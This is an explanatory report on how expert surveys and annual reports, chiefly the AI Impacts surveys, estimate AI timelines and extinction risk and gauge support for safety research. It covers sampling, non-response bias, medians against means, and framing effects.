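# Expert surveys and annual reports as evidence about AI progress and attention to AI safety

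## What these surveys and reports are, and what they are used to show

Journalists, officials and researchers get most of the figures they quote about the pace of AI progress and the amount of work on AI safety from a small set of expert surveys and annual reports. These figures include estimates of when "human-level AI" will arrive and counts of the people who work on AI safety. The publications use different methods to produce their numbers, so the numbers can be wrong in different ways.

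The most familiar of these sources is the survey of researchers, a questionnaire sent to people chosen for their knowledge of AI that asks them for dates, probabilities or priorities. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at the main AI conferences since 2016, runs the largest. Katja Grace, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the group's 2023 survey, argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that researchers can make educated guesses about AI's future because they know the technology and how it has developed. They add that expertise in AI research is a different skill from forecasting.

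A panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs one that Connacher Murphy, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month it surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a measured record of accurate forecasts. If two separate surveys give different dates, the later one may have reached different people. A panel's organisers can check whether the same people have changed their minds, as the institute did when it compared its first and eighth rounds in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. However, panels lose members, and those who leave may think differently from those who stay. The organisers still have the leavers' earlier answers, as the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) points out, so they can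 compare the two groups.

Annual reports mostly collect evidence that other people have produced, such as test scores, investment totals, new laws and published experiments. Examples include the Stanford AI Index, the State of AI Report and the International AI Safety Report. Their editors choose what to include, and events can overtake the reports before the next edition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, cites the International AI Safety Report as an example of this. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and its writers had to issue two updates that autumn before the second edition appeared in February 2026.

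Other evidence comes from counting people, papers and money: the staff of organisations that work on AI safety, the papers a database search finds on certain subjects, or the total value of grants. A count has no survey question for respondents to misread, but whoever does the counting must decide what qualifies as safety research. Two careful people who decide this differently will get different totals for the same field.

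### The two inferences

Readers use this material to support two conclusions. One is that AI will reach some level of ability by some date.

By itself, a survey shows only that the people who answered, asked in a particular way, named a particular year. It supports a forecast about the world only if several other things are true. The respondents must resemble the researchers whose opinion is of interest, they must understand the level of AI in question in roughly the same way, and the year they give must not depend much on how the question was worded. Researchers must also be good at this sort of prediction, and the evidence for this is the weakest. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody has a track record of forecasting human-level AI, because nobody has had repeated chances to be proved right or wrong about it. They also describe a pattern in old predictions, where forecasters placed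 human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, but they caution that this finding comes from a limited dataset.

Annual reports can support the same conclusion using trends in measured performance rather than opinion. This evidence supports the conclusion only if the tests represent the ability in question and the trend continues.

The other conclusion is that safety gets too little attention. Readers base this on the counts and on surveys in which researchers say that society should give safety work a higher priority. A low count is some evidence of what writers on charitable giving call neglectedness, meaning that few resources go to a problem, so a little more might achieve a lot. But to conclude that attention is too low, a reader also needs an idea of how much would be enough, which no count provides. The count would also have to cover work inside AI companies,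 which outsiders cannot see well, and extra people and money would need useful work to do. A survey majority in favour of more safety research does not settle any of this, since it records what researchers want without measuring how much research already exists.

The two conclusions are also connected, because how much safety work is enough depends partly on how soon powerful systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. Someone who is wrong about when they will arrive will therefore also misjudge how neglected safety work is.

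### How to read the figures

The *population* is everyone the pollsters want to learn about, such as all active AI researchers. The *sample* is the part of the population they invite. If they choose the sample at random, they can calculate how far its answers are likely to differ from the population's. They can't do this if they invite whoever attended a certain conference, however many people reply.

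The *response rate* is the share of those invited who answered. Many readers take it as a mark of quality, and survey methodologists used to do the same. They have since become more doubtful. AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022), an overview from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, tells readers to treat all response rates with scepticism, because some of the surveys with the least error have had fairly low ones. The real danger is *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who do not. For an average, the size of the error is simple to write down:

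bias = (share who did not answer) × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

If either factor is close to zero, so is the bias. Gallup, the polling company, likewise says that a low response rate does no harm as long as the people who reply do not differ systematically in their opinions from those who decline.

Evidence collected by the National Research Council shows that a low response rate can bias a survey but doesn't always do so. The Pew Research Center ran the same questions in a quick survey with a 25% response rate and in a slower, more thorough one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons, and the other seven differed by 4 to 8 percentage points. Low response rates distorted surveys about volunteering much more. People who volunteer are also more willing to fill in questionnaires, so as response rates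 fell, volunteers made up a growing share of respondents, which hid any decline in volunteering. Statisticians could not correct this by reweighting the answers by age or sex, because volunteers were also more likely to respond within each group.

Surveys about the future of AI look more like the volunteering case than the Pew one, because a person's view of the subject can decide whether they take part. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from the perspective of people who already expect catastrophe, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His refusal shows how a survey could end up overrepresenting researchers who expect catastrophe,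 though one case cannot show how large that bias is.

Pollsters must also decide how to summarize many answers in one number. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The *median* is the middle answer when they are sorted. In the following invented example, seven researchers say how many years remain until human-level AI, and then the two most cautious change their answers.

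| Invented answers, in years | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 500, 1,000 | 229 | 25 |

Two people's answers moved the mean by two centuries but left the median unchanged, which is why most surveys of AI timelines report medians. A median can also include the answer "never", which can't be averaged with years. But a median hides disagreement, so someone who saw only the two medians would think the answers were the same in both rows.

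A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or form rather than its substance. Sarma and colleagues estimate that in surveys of AI researchers, framing can shift forecasts for the same level of AI by 10 to 15 years, which is as large as many of the shifts in opinion that make headlines.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks let researchers compare systems, but scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmark's release, according to the RAND review, and then cannot show further progress. Test questions also leak into the text that companies use to train their models, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

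### The poll of 1972

The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published its results in *Nature* the following year. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Very little else about the method has survived, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself.

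Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that 27% of the poll's respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Respondents also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

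These answers are surprisingly cautious for a field with a reputation for early hype. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median choice was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was typically thirty to forty. Grace takes this as a sign that researchers did not always say "twenty years". The comparison is rough, because respondents seem to have had only five options, and someone who expected 35 years may have ticked 50. Nobody asked them how confident they were. Still, the poll has 63 answers to this question, while the collection of forecasts that Grace consulted has only eleven others from before 1980, most of them public statements by people with a reason to sound hopeful. No machine of the kind described existed by 2022, fifty years after 1972, so about three in five respondents guessed too early.

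Muehlhauser knew of no further survey on the question until 2005.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013

Two Oxford philosophers, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, ran the poll that did most to bring such figures into public debate. They wrote to four groups: participants in conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of the about 550 people invited, 170 (31%) replied, including 107 computer scientists and 20 philosophers.

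The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median year was between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance. Respondents thought it likely that machines far more capable than people would follow within another 30 years, and they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. The choice of median mattered because, among the most cited researchers, the mean year for a 90% chance was almost a century later than the median.

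Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence* (2014), a widely read book on the dangers of advanced AI, to argue that human-level machines were likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that this made the respondents' existing beliefs seem scientifically credible. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and people who consider the question confused had little reason to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

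Müller and Bostrom tried to measure non-response bias in their survey. They picked 28 people who had not replied, pressed them by personal email and got three answers. The two from the most cited researchers put human-level machines earlier than that group's mean and median. The third, from the philosophy and theory conferences, gave dates earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that those who had not replied expected later dates, but they admitted that three answers could not settle the matter. The check is also open to non-response bias, since 25 of the 28 still did not reply, and a follow-up of this sort needs a high response rate to be worth much. The possible error is considerable. If the 69% who did not answer the survey would have given dates ten years later on average than those who did, the survey's mean was about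 seven years too early. The US government requires an analysis of non-response bias for its own surveys whenever the expected response rate is below 80%. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to gauge perceptions and were not offering well-founded predictions.

This survey's answers are from 2012 and 2013, years before the first large language models, but some summaries have treated it as a new survey since a copy of the paper went up on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025. A journal published AI Impacts' 2023 survey in October 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* also presented it as new that month. The date to look for is when people answered the questions, which can be years before publication.

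Writers also mix up the surveys' definitions. Sarma and colleagues quote Müller and Bostrom's wording as though AI Impacts had used it, but AI Impacts asks about a much higher standard: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate in its 2023 survey was 2047, inside the range that Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a decade earlier. The later respondents were therefore giving about the same date for a far more demanding achievement, but someone who believed that both surveys asked the same question would conclude that expert opinion had not changed.

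## The AI Impacts surveys: how they are made and when researchers expect human-level AI

Most of the dates people quote for human-level AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest date is 2042, based on answers that researchers gave in December 2024 and results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The organisers choose whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers, and some of these choices change the date by decades while others hardly affect it.

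### From the invitation to the questionnaire

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences, where most machine learning research appears. For the first round, they wrote to authors from the 2015 meetings of two conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). In 2022 they used the same two conferences but wrote to a random half of the authors, because another survey was using the other half. They added three conferences and a journal in 2023, and kept the same six venues in 2024.

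*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, checks whether the added venues affected the results. Authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four new venues gave dates only three months apart for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better than people. On a similar question about every occupation, their dates were about six years apart. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts moved by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations, so the wider sample explains little of the change.

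In 2023 the organisers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded.

Each researcher gets an individual email that describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that a vague invitation makes people less likely to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. The emails do link to earlier rounds and name some of the organisers, so recipients can find out more. In 2023 the organisers offered $50 to one small group of invitees and nothing to another. The response rate was substantially higher in the group offered money, so they then offered it to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes, and people who didn't respond got at least four reminders. Critics still dispute how well these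 measures protect against non-response bias, mainly in the answers about catastrophe.

Software randomly assigns each respondent only some of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so the organisers can cover many topics without making the questionnaire long. This is why the two main dates in the 2023 survey come from 1,714 and 774 answers, although 2,778 people took part. Because the assignment is random, the people who answer a given question should differ from the other respondents only by chance.

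Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The organisers even kept a mistake in one version of the question about tasks, where people give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead instead of the 10, 20 and 50 years used in the other questions. Correcting this would have made the rounds harder to compare.

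A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), used different wording. It asked machine learning researchers about machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is a lower bar than doing so at every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the new definition as a reason not to compare the results directly, so the series has no directly comparable measurement between 2016 and 2022.

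### What the four rounds found

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. In the first, respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the second, they forecast the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

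| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts differ from the table by a year or two. The HLMI date from the 2022 survey also appears as 2059, probably because of rounding, since the organisers describe that forecast as 37 years ahead. The original paper on the 2016 survey put FAOL 122 years ahead, which would be 2138.

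The number of respondents in the last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate and both dates come second-hand from a report on a Hungarian business news site, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). According to this report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, then removed almost a quarter of the respondents, whom they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Nobody knows how common mistaken invitations were among those who didn't answer, so the response rate among the intended researchers could be higher or lower than 10%.

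The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 round, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the 14 months after that. Portfolio.hu points out that the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to changed forecasts.

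The shift between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be explained by chance differences in who answered. The organisers tested it on the half of respondents who named years directly, and found that chance would produce a shift this large about once in 10,000 times for HLMI and once in 200 for FAOL.

Forecasts about specific tasks moved much less. Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do things like fold laundry or write a bestselling novel, and for the 32 tasks in both rounds the average forecast moved only one year earlier. This is partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within about a decade, which left little room for a big shift. The comparison with 2016 is harder to explain. Respondents in the later rounds put 15 of the 18 tasks that can be compared further off than respondents in 2016 had, yet they expected HLMI, which requires machines to do every task,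 sooner. These answers don't seem to come from a single worked-out view of how AI will develop, and Grace lists inconsistent predictions among the survey's main weaknesses.

### How the answers become one year

Respondents predict when human-level AI will arrive by giving three pairs of years and probabilities rather than a single year. Half of them receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The others receive three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and give a probability for each. Each respondent gets the same question format throughout the survey.

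The analysts first turn each person's three pairs into a continuous curve, F(t), which gives the probability that HLMI will have arrived t years from now. They need curves because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, which cannot be averaged together directly.

For the published results they used the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. The chance of arrival at around time t is proportional to

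t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, it minimises

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The analysts then average everyone's curves. For each future year, they add up the probabilities that the N respondents' curves give and divide by N:

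average F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

In an invented example, three respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. For each respondent, a gamma curve with k = 2 passes very close to all three answers. The formula for the curve is F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ), and θ is about 8.9 for Ana, 14.9 for Ben and 119 for Chloe.

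| Respondent | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Probability after 25 years | Probability after 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 15, 35 | 77% | 86% |
| Ben | 8, 25, 58 | 50% | 62% |
| Chloe | 60, 200, 460 | 2% | 3% |
| Mean of the three | | 43% | 50% |
| Median of the three | | 50% | 62% |

Taking the middle probability for each year would give a headline of 25 years. AI Impacts used the average instead, which would give 31 years, an answer nobody in the example gave. Similarly, 2047 isn't the middle researcher's answer. It is the midpoint of the combined curve, which is why it is sometimes called the median forecast.

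The analysts average probabilities rather than years because a few very long answers would dominate a mean of years. If Chloe had said 2,000 years instead of 200, the average of the curves would move only from 31 years to 32, because her probability for the next few decades is already close to zero and can't fall much further. The choice of method matters a lot for the real answers because some people write "never", which the analysts of the 2023 round recorded as 100 million years. Among respondents who named years for FAOL in that round, the mean time to a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

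### The choice of curve and average

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much these technical choices matter. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the work, and the group planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds.

The gamma distribution describes some people's beliefs poorly. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The fitting rule allows such errors because it penalizes the gap between 90% and 99.98% no more than an equal gap around 50%, although the first is a much bigger change in belief. Adamczewski replaced the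 gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer. This barely changed the combined result, since errors in individual curves mostly disappear in the average.

The choice between the mean and the median has a large effect. In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it, because a minority who expect human-level AI soon raise the mean at first and a minority who doubt that it will ever come lower it later. For FAOL, the doubters lower the mean so much that the average of the gamma curves doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

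Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better. He chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether an analyst combines probabilities or years. Statisticians have also proposed the *geometric mean of odds*, which gives more weight to extreme predictions. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average drops only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1%. Whether this extra weight is reasonable depends on whether researchers who give tiny probabilities have good grounds for them or are merely overconfident. The method doesn't work on this survey anyway, because many fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one decides the result.

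A single line on a chart also hides how much the respondents disagree. Adamczewski found that the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The average falls between them, and few researchers gave answers close to it.

### Two framing effects

The form of the question affects the result more than the choice of curve does. In 2023, respondents who named the years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057, 34 years away. Software assigned people to the two forms at random, so the two groups should have had the same opinions on average. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

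The same effect appears in the raw answers, before any curves are fitted. Respondents who were asked to name years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those who were given periods and asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and reached 50% only for 40 years. The difference was larger for FAOL. Respondents who named years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while those asked about 50 years ahead gave a median probability of 10%.

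It isn't clear why fixed years lead to later forecasts, though the organisers have seen the effect since 2016. People may take the numbers in a question as a hint about which answers are sensible. The effect doesn't cancel the shift towards earlier forecasts between 2022 and 2023, since even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The other framing effect is the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, which was 56 years in the newest round. By their definitions, the two should arrive at almost the same time, with FAOL first if anything. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complex task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation.

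The organisers don't know what explains the gap, but differences between the questions could contribute. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents also estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate may well lead to a later date than thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also think that an occupation involves more than its individual tasks.

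Another possible reason is that some respondents misread the question. The definition of FAOL includes an explicit instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay of decades. If some respondents also missed this instruction, part of the gap is due to a misunderstanding.

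There are arguments for trusting either date. People answering the FAOL question think about specific jobs first, so their answers may be more considered. But the HLMI date is closer to a third estimate from the 2023 round. The organisers asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This estimate also has problems, because it assumes a constant pace and each answer covers only one area of AI.

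### What to make of a gap of 56 years

The same survey gives two dates for when AI researchers expect human-level AI, 2042 and 2098, depending on which of two questions is used. The gap between these dates is about three times as large as the change in the HLMI date since 2016.

Adamczewski found that the HLMI results, which give the earlier date, have been reported far more widely than the FAOL results, although the organisers give them equal prominence. *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the reanalysis and offered a bet to people who expect human-level AI much sooner than the median expert.

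Adamczewski's solution is to pool the answers to both questions and report a range. The table below compares the pooled result with separate analyses of each question, all using the 2023 answers. The table's FAOL date differs slightly from the published 2116.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
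| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling moves the 50% date from the familiar 2047 to 2073, though part of that shift comes from the switch to the median. Adamczewski advises against quoting 2073 by itself and suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Individual researchers disagree far more than this range suggests. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

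Pooling makes sense if both questions are imperfect measures of the same belief, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled date describes neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling, and nobody can check whether it is justified without asking researchers what they meant. A writer can avoid the problem, even in a single sentence, by giving both dates, 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

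The survey is better evidence of how researchers' expectations have changed than of when they expect human-level AI. If the way a question is asked shifts answers by a similar amount each time, the error largely cancels out when you compare rounds. Both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022, HLMI by 18 years in total and FAOL by 66. So researchers who publish at these venues expect human-level AI considerably sooner than they did in 2022.

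### An old result with few company staff

The organisers closed the 2023 survey in late October, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released a preprint of the results in January 2024. The 2024 results took 21 months. They came out almost a year after Grace described them, in October 2025, as coming soon.

As a result, other writers unknowingly relied on older answers. An April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, although AI Impacts had by then held newer answers for 16 months.

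The delay also makes the 2042 date a weaker guide to opinion today. The forecast moved by 13 years in one 14-month period and by five years in the next, and the newest answers are now two years old. Researchers may well have changed their minds by a similar amount since then. Extending the trend to estimate the current date would be a mistake, because the two shifts differed so much in size and the date hardly moved in the six years before them.

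According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers think the survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Only people who publish there are invited. Industry researchers who are invited are also less likely to respond. When the organisers looked up random samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents.

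There is some evidence that company staff would give earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that staff at one leading company, Anthropic, expect much faster progress than the American public does, but that comparison doesn't include other researchers.

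People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and in 2023 respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. This too suggests that a representative survey would have produced a slightly earlier date.

Adding the missing company staff might not change the headline forecast much. Suppose they make up a tenth of the field, the survey missed all of them, and each would give a 90% chance of HLMI by the year when everyone else's average reaches 50%. Including them would raise the average for that year to 54%. The 2023 forecast rose from a 20% chance by 2031 to 50% by 2047, or about two percentage points a year, so the 50% date would move earlier by only two years or a little more.

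That calculation gives everyone's opinion equal weight. Company staff can see unreleased systems, and a reader who thinks this makes them better judges would want to see their answers separately. But the staff may have joined these companies because they already expected rapid progress, in which case their earlier dates would depend less on what they have seen at work.

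## What researchers say about risk and safety when asked in different ways

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. Between those two rounds, University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only about 3% named existential risk, the danger of extinction or a similar catastrophe, as their main worry about AI. This seems to contradict the AI Impacts results.

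### The two questions and the people who answered them

The main AI Impacts question asks for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of the respondents get this general version. A quarter get a version in which the catastrophe happens because people can't control advanced AI, and another quarter get one that covers only the next 100 years. In a separate question, everyone divides 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the latter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for 2023:

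| Question | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The medians for the general version and for loss of control are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But the shares of the two groups who gave 10% or more differed by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance. The difference was enough to double the median because people prefer round numbers and few answer between 5% and 10%.

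The rise between 2023 and 2024 looks less dramatic for the same reason. The median on the general version doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio.hu. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more in 2024, compared with about 47% in 2023. So the median doubled because roughly one more respondent in twenty chose 10% or higher. That shift is small, though chance alone would rarely produce it, and it could reflect a change in who answered as well as a change of mind. Language models now give about the same figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 10.0% from 241 models asked the general question, though their answers probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts.

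The UCL survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

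The UCL team listed all 165,226 people who had submitted work in four AI-related categories on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and wrote to a random selection of them. This list was broader than AI Impacts' list of authors from six AI venues because it included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it.

| | AI Impacts, October 2023 | AI Impacts, December 2024 | UCL, June–July 2024 |
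|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 18,459 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| People in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Published response rate | 15% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Result | Median of 5% | Median of 10% | 3.4% name existential risk |

The published response rates aren't quite comparable. UCL's rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but its analysis covered only 4.3% of those invited. If AI Impacts had counted everyone who opened its 2023 survey, its rate would have been about 18%.

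### Why both results can be true

The two questions measure different things. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but is almost certain that people will use it to spread lies. This person would answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL without contradiction.

AI Impacts' own respondents seem to think this way. The survey also describes eleven worrying scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were this concerned about dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control and about inequality. For the two scenarios involving powerful AI with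 the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. The order was much the same in 2023. Disinformation also came first when the UCL team gave its respondents a list of possible harms to choose from.

Experts also rank risks differently when asked for their top concerns than when asked how severe each risk would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of risks in their own areas and picked their three top concerns from a list of 24. Overreliance on and unsafe use of AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. No risk was a top concern for more than 27% of the experts.

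The 3% figure depends partly on how the UCL team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although the AI Impacts question explicitly covers disempowerment, and loss of control is one of the main routes to the catastrophe it describes. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation. But a fair comparison would also merge the categories about how people use AI. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these worries would still be far ahead.

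These differences don't fully resolve the tension. In 2024, 26% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 25% or more. Many people who firmly believed that would presumably name it as their main worry, yet only about 8% did, even on the broadest reading of the UCL categories. The broader sample may explain part of this, and some respondents may have had in mind a form of disempowerment that UCL would have put in another category, such as the concentration of power. Researchers probably also hold many of these high probabilities loosely, giving a number when asked but not letting it dominate their thinking about AI otherwise.

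The UCL result is poor evidence that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, since nobody asked them how likely it was, and the AI Impacts result doesn't show that extinction is their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues claim more than their question supports when they say that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, a term the survey didn't define, is inevitable.

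### More safety research, but no agreement on speed

AI Impacts asks researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share of respondents who answered "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. A majority giving these answers doesn't by itself show that safety research is neglected.

The question defines safety research as work whose main aim is to minimize the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. Its examples range from research on long-term existential risks to policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI, so people with very different worries can all favor more safety research. In 2023 the organisers added research on bias in AI to the examples shown to half of the respondents, to test whether this would increase support, and found no measurable difference.

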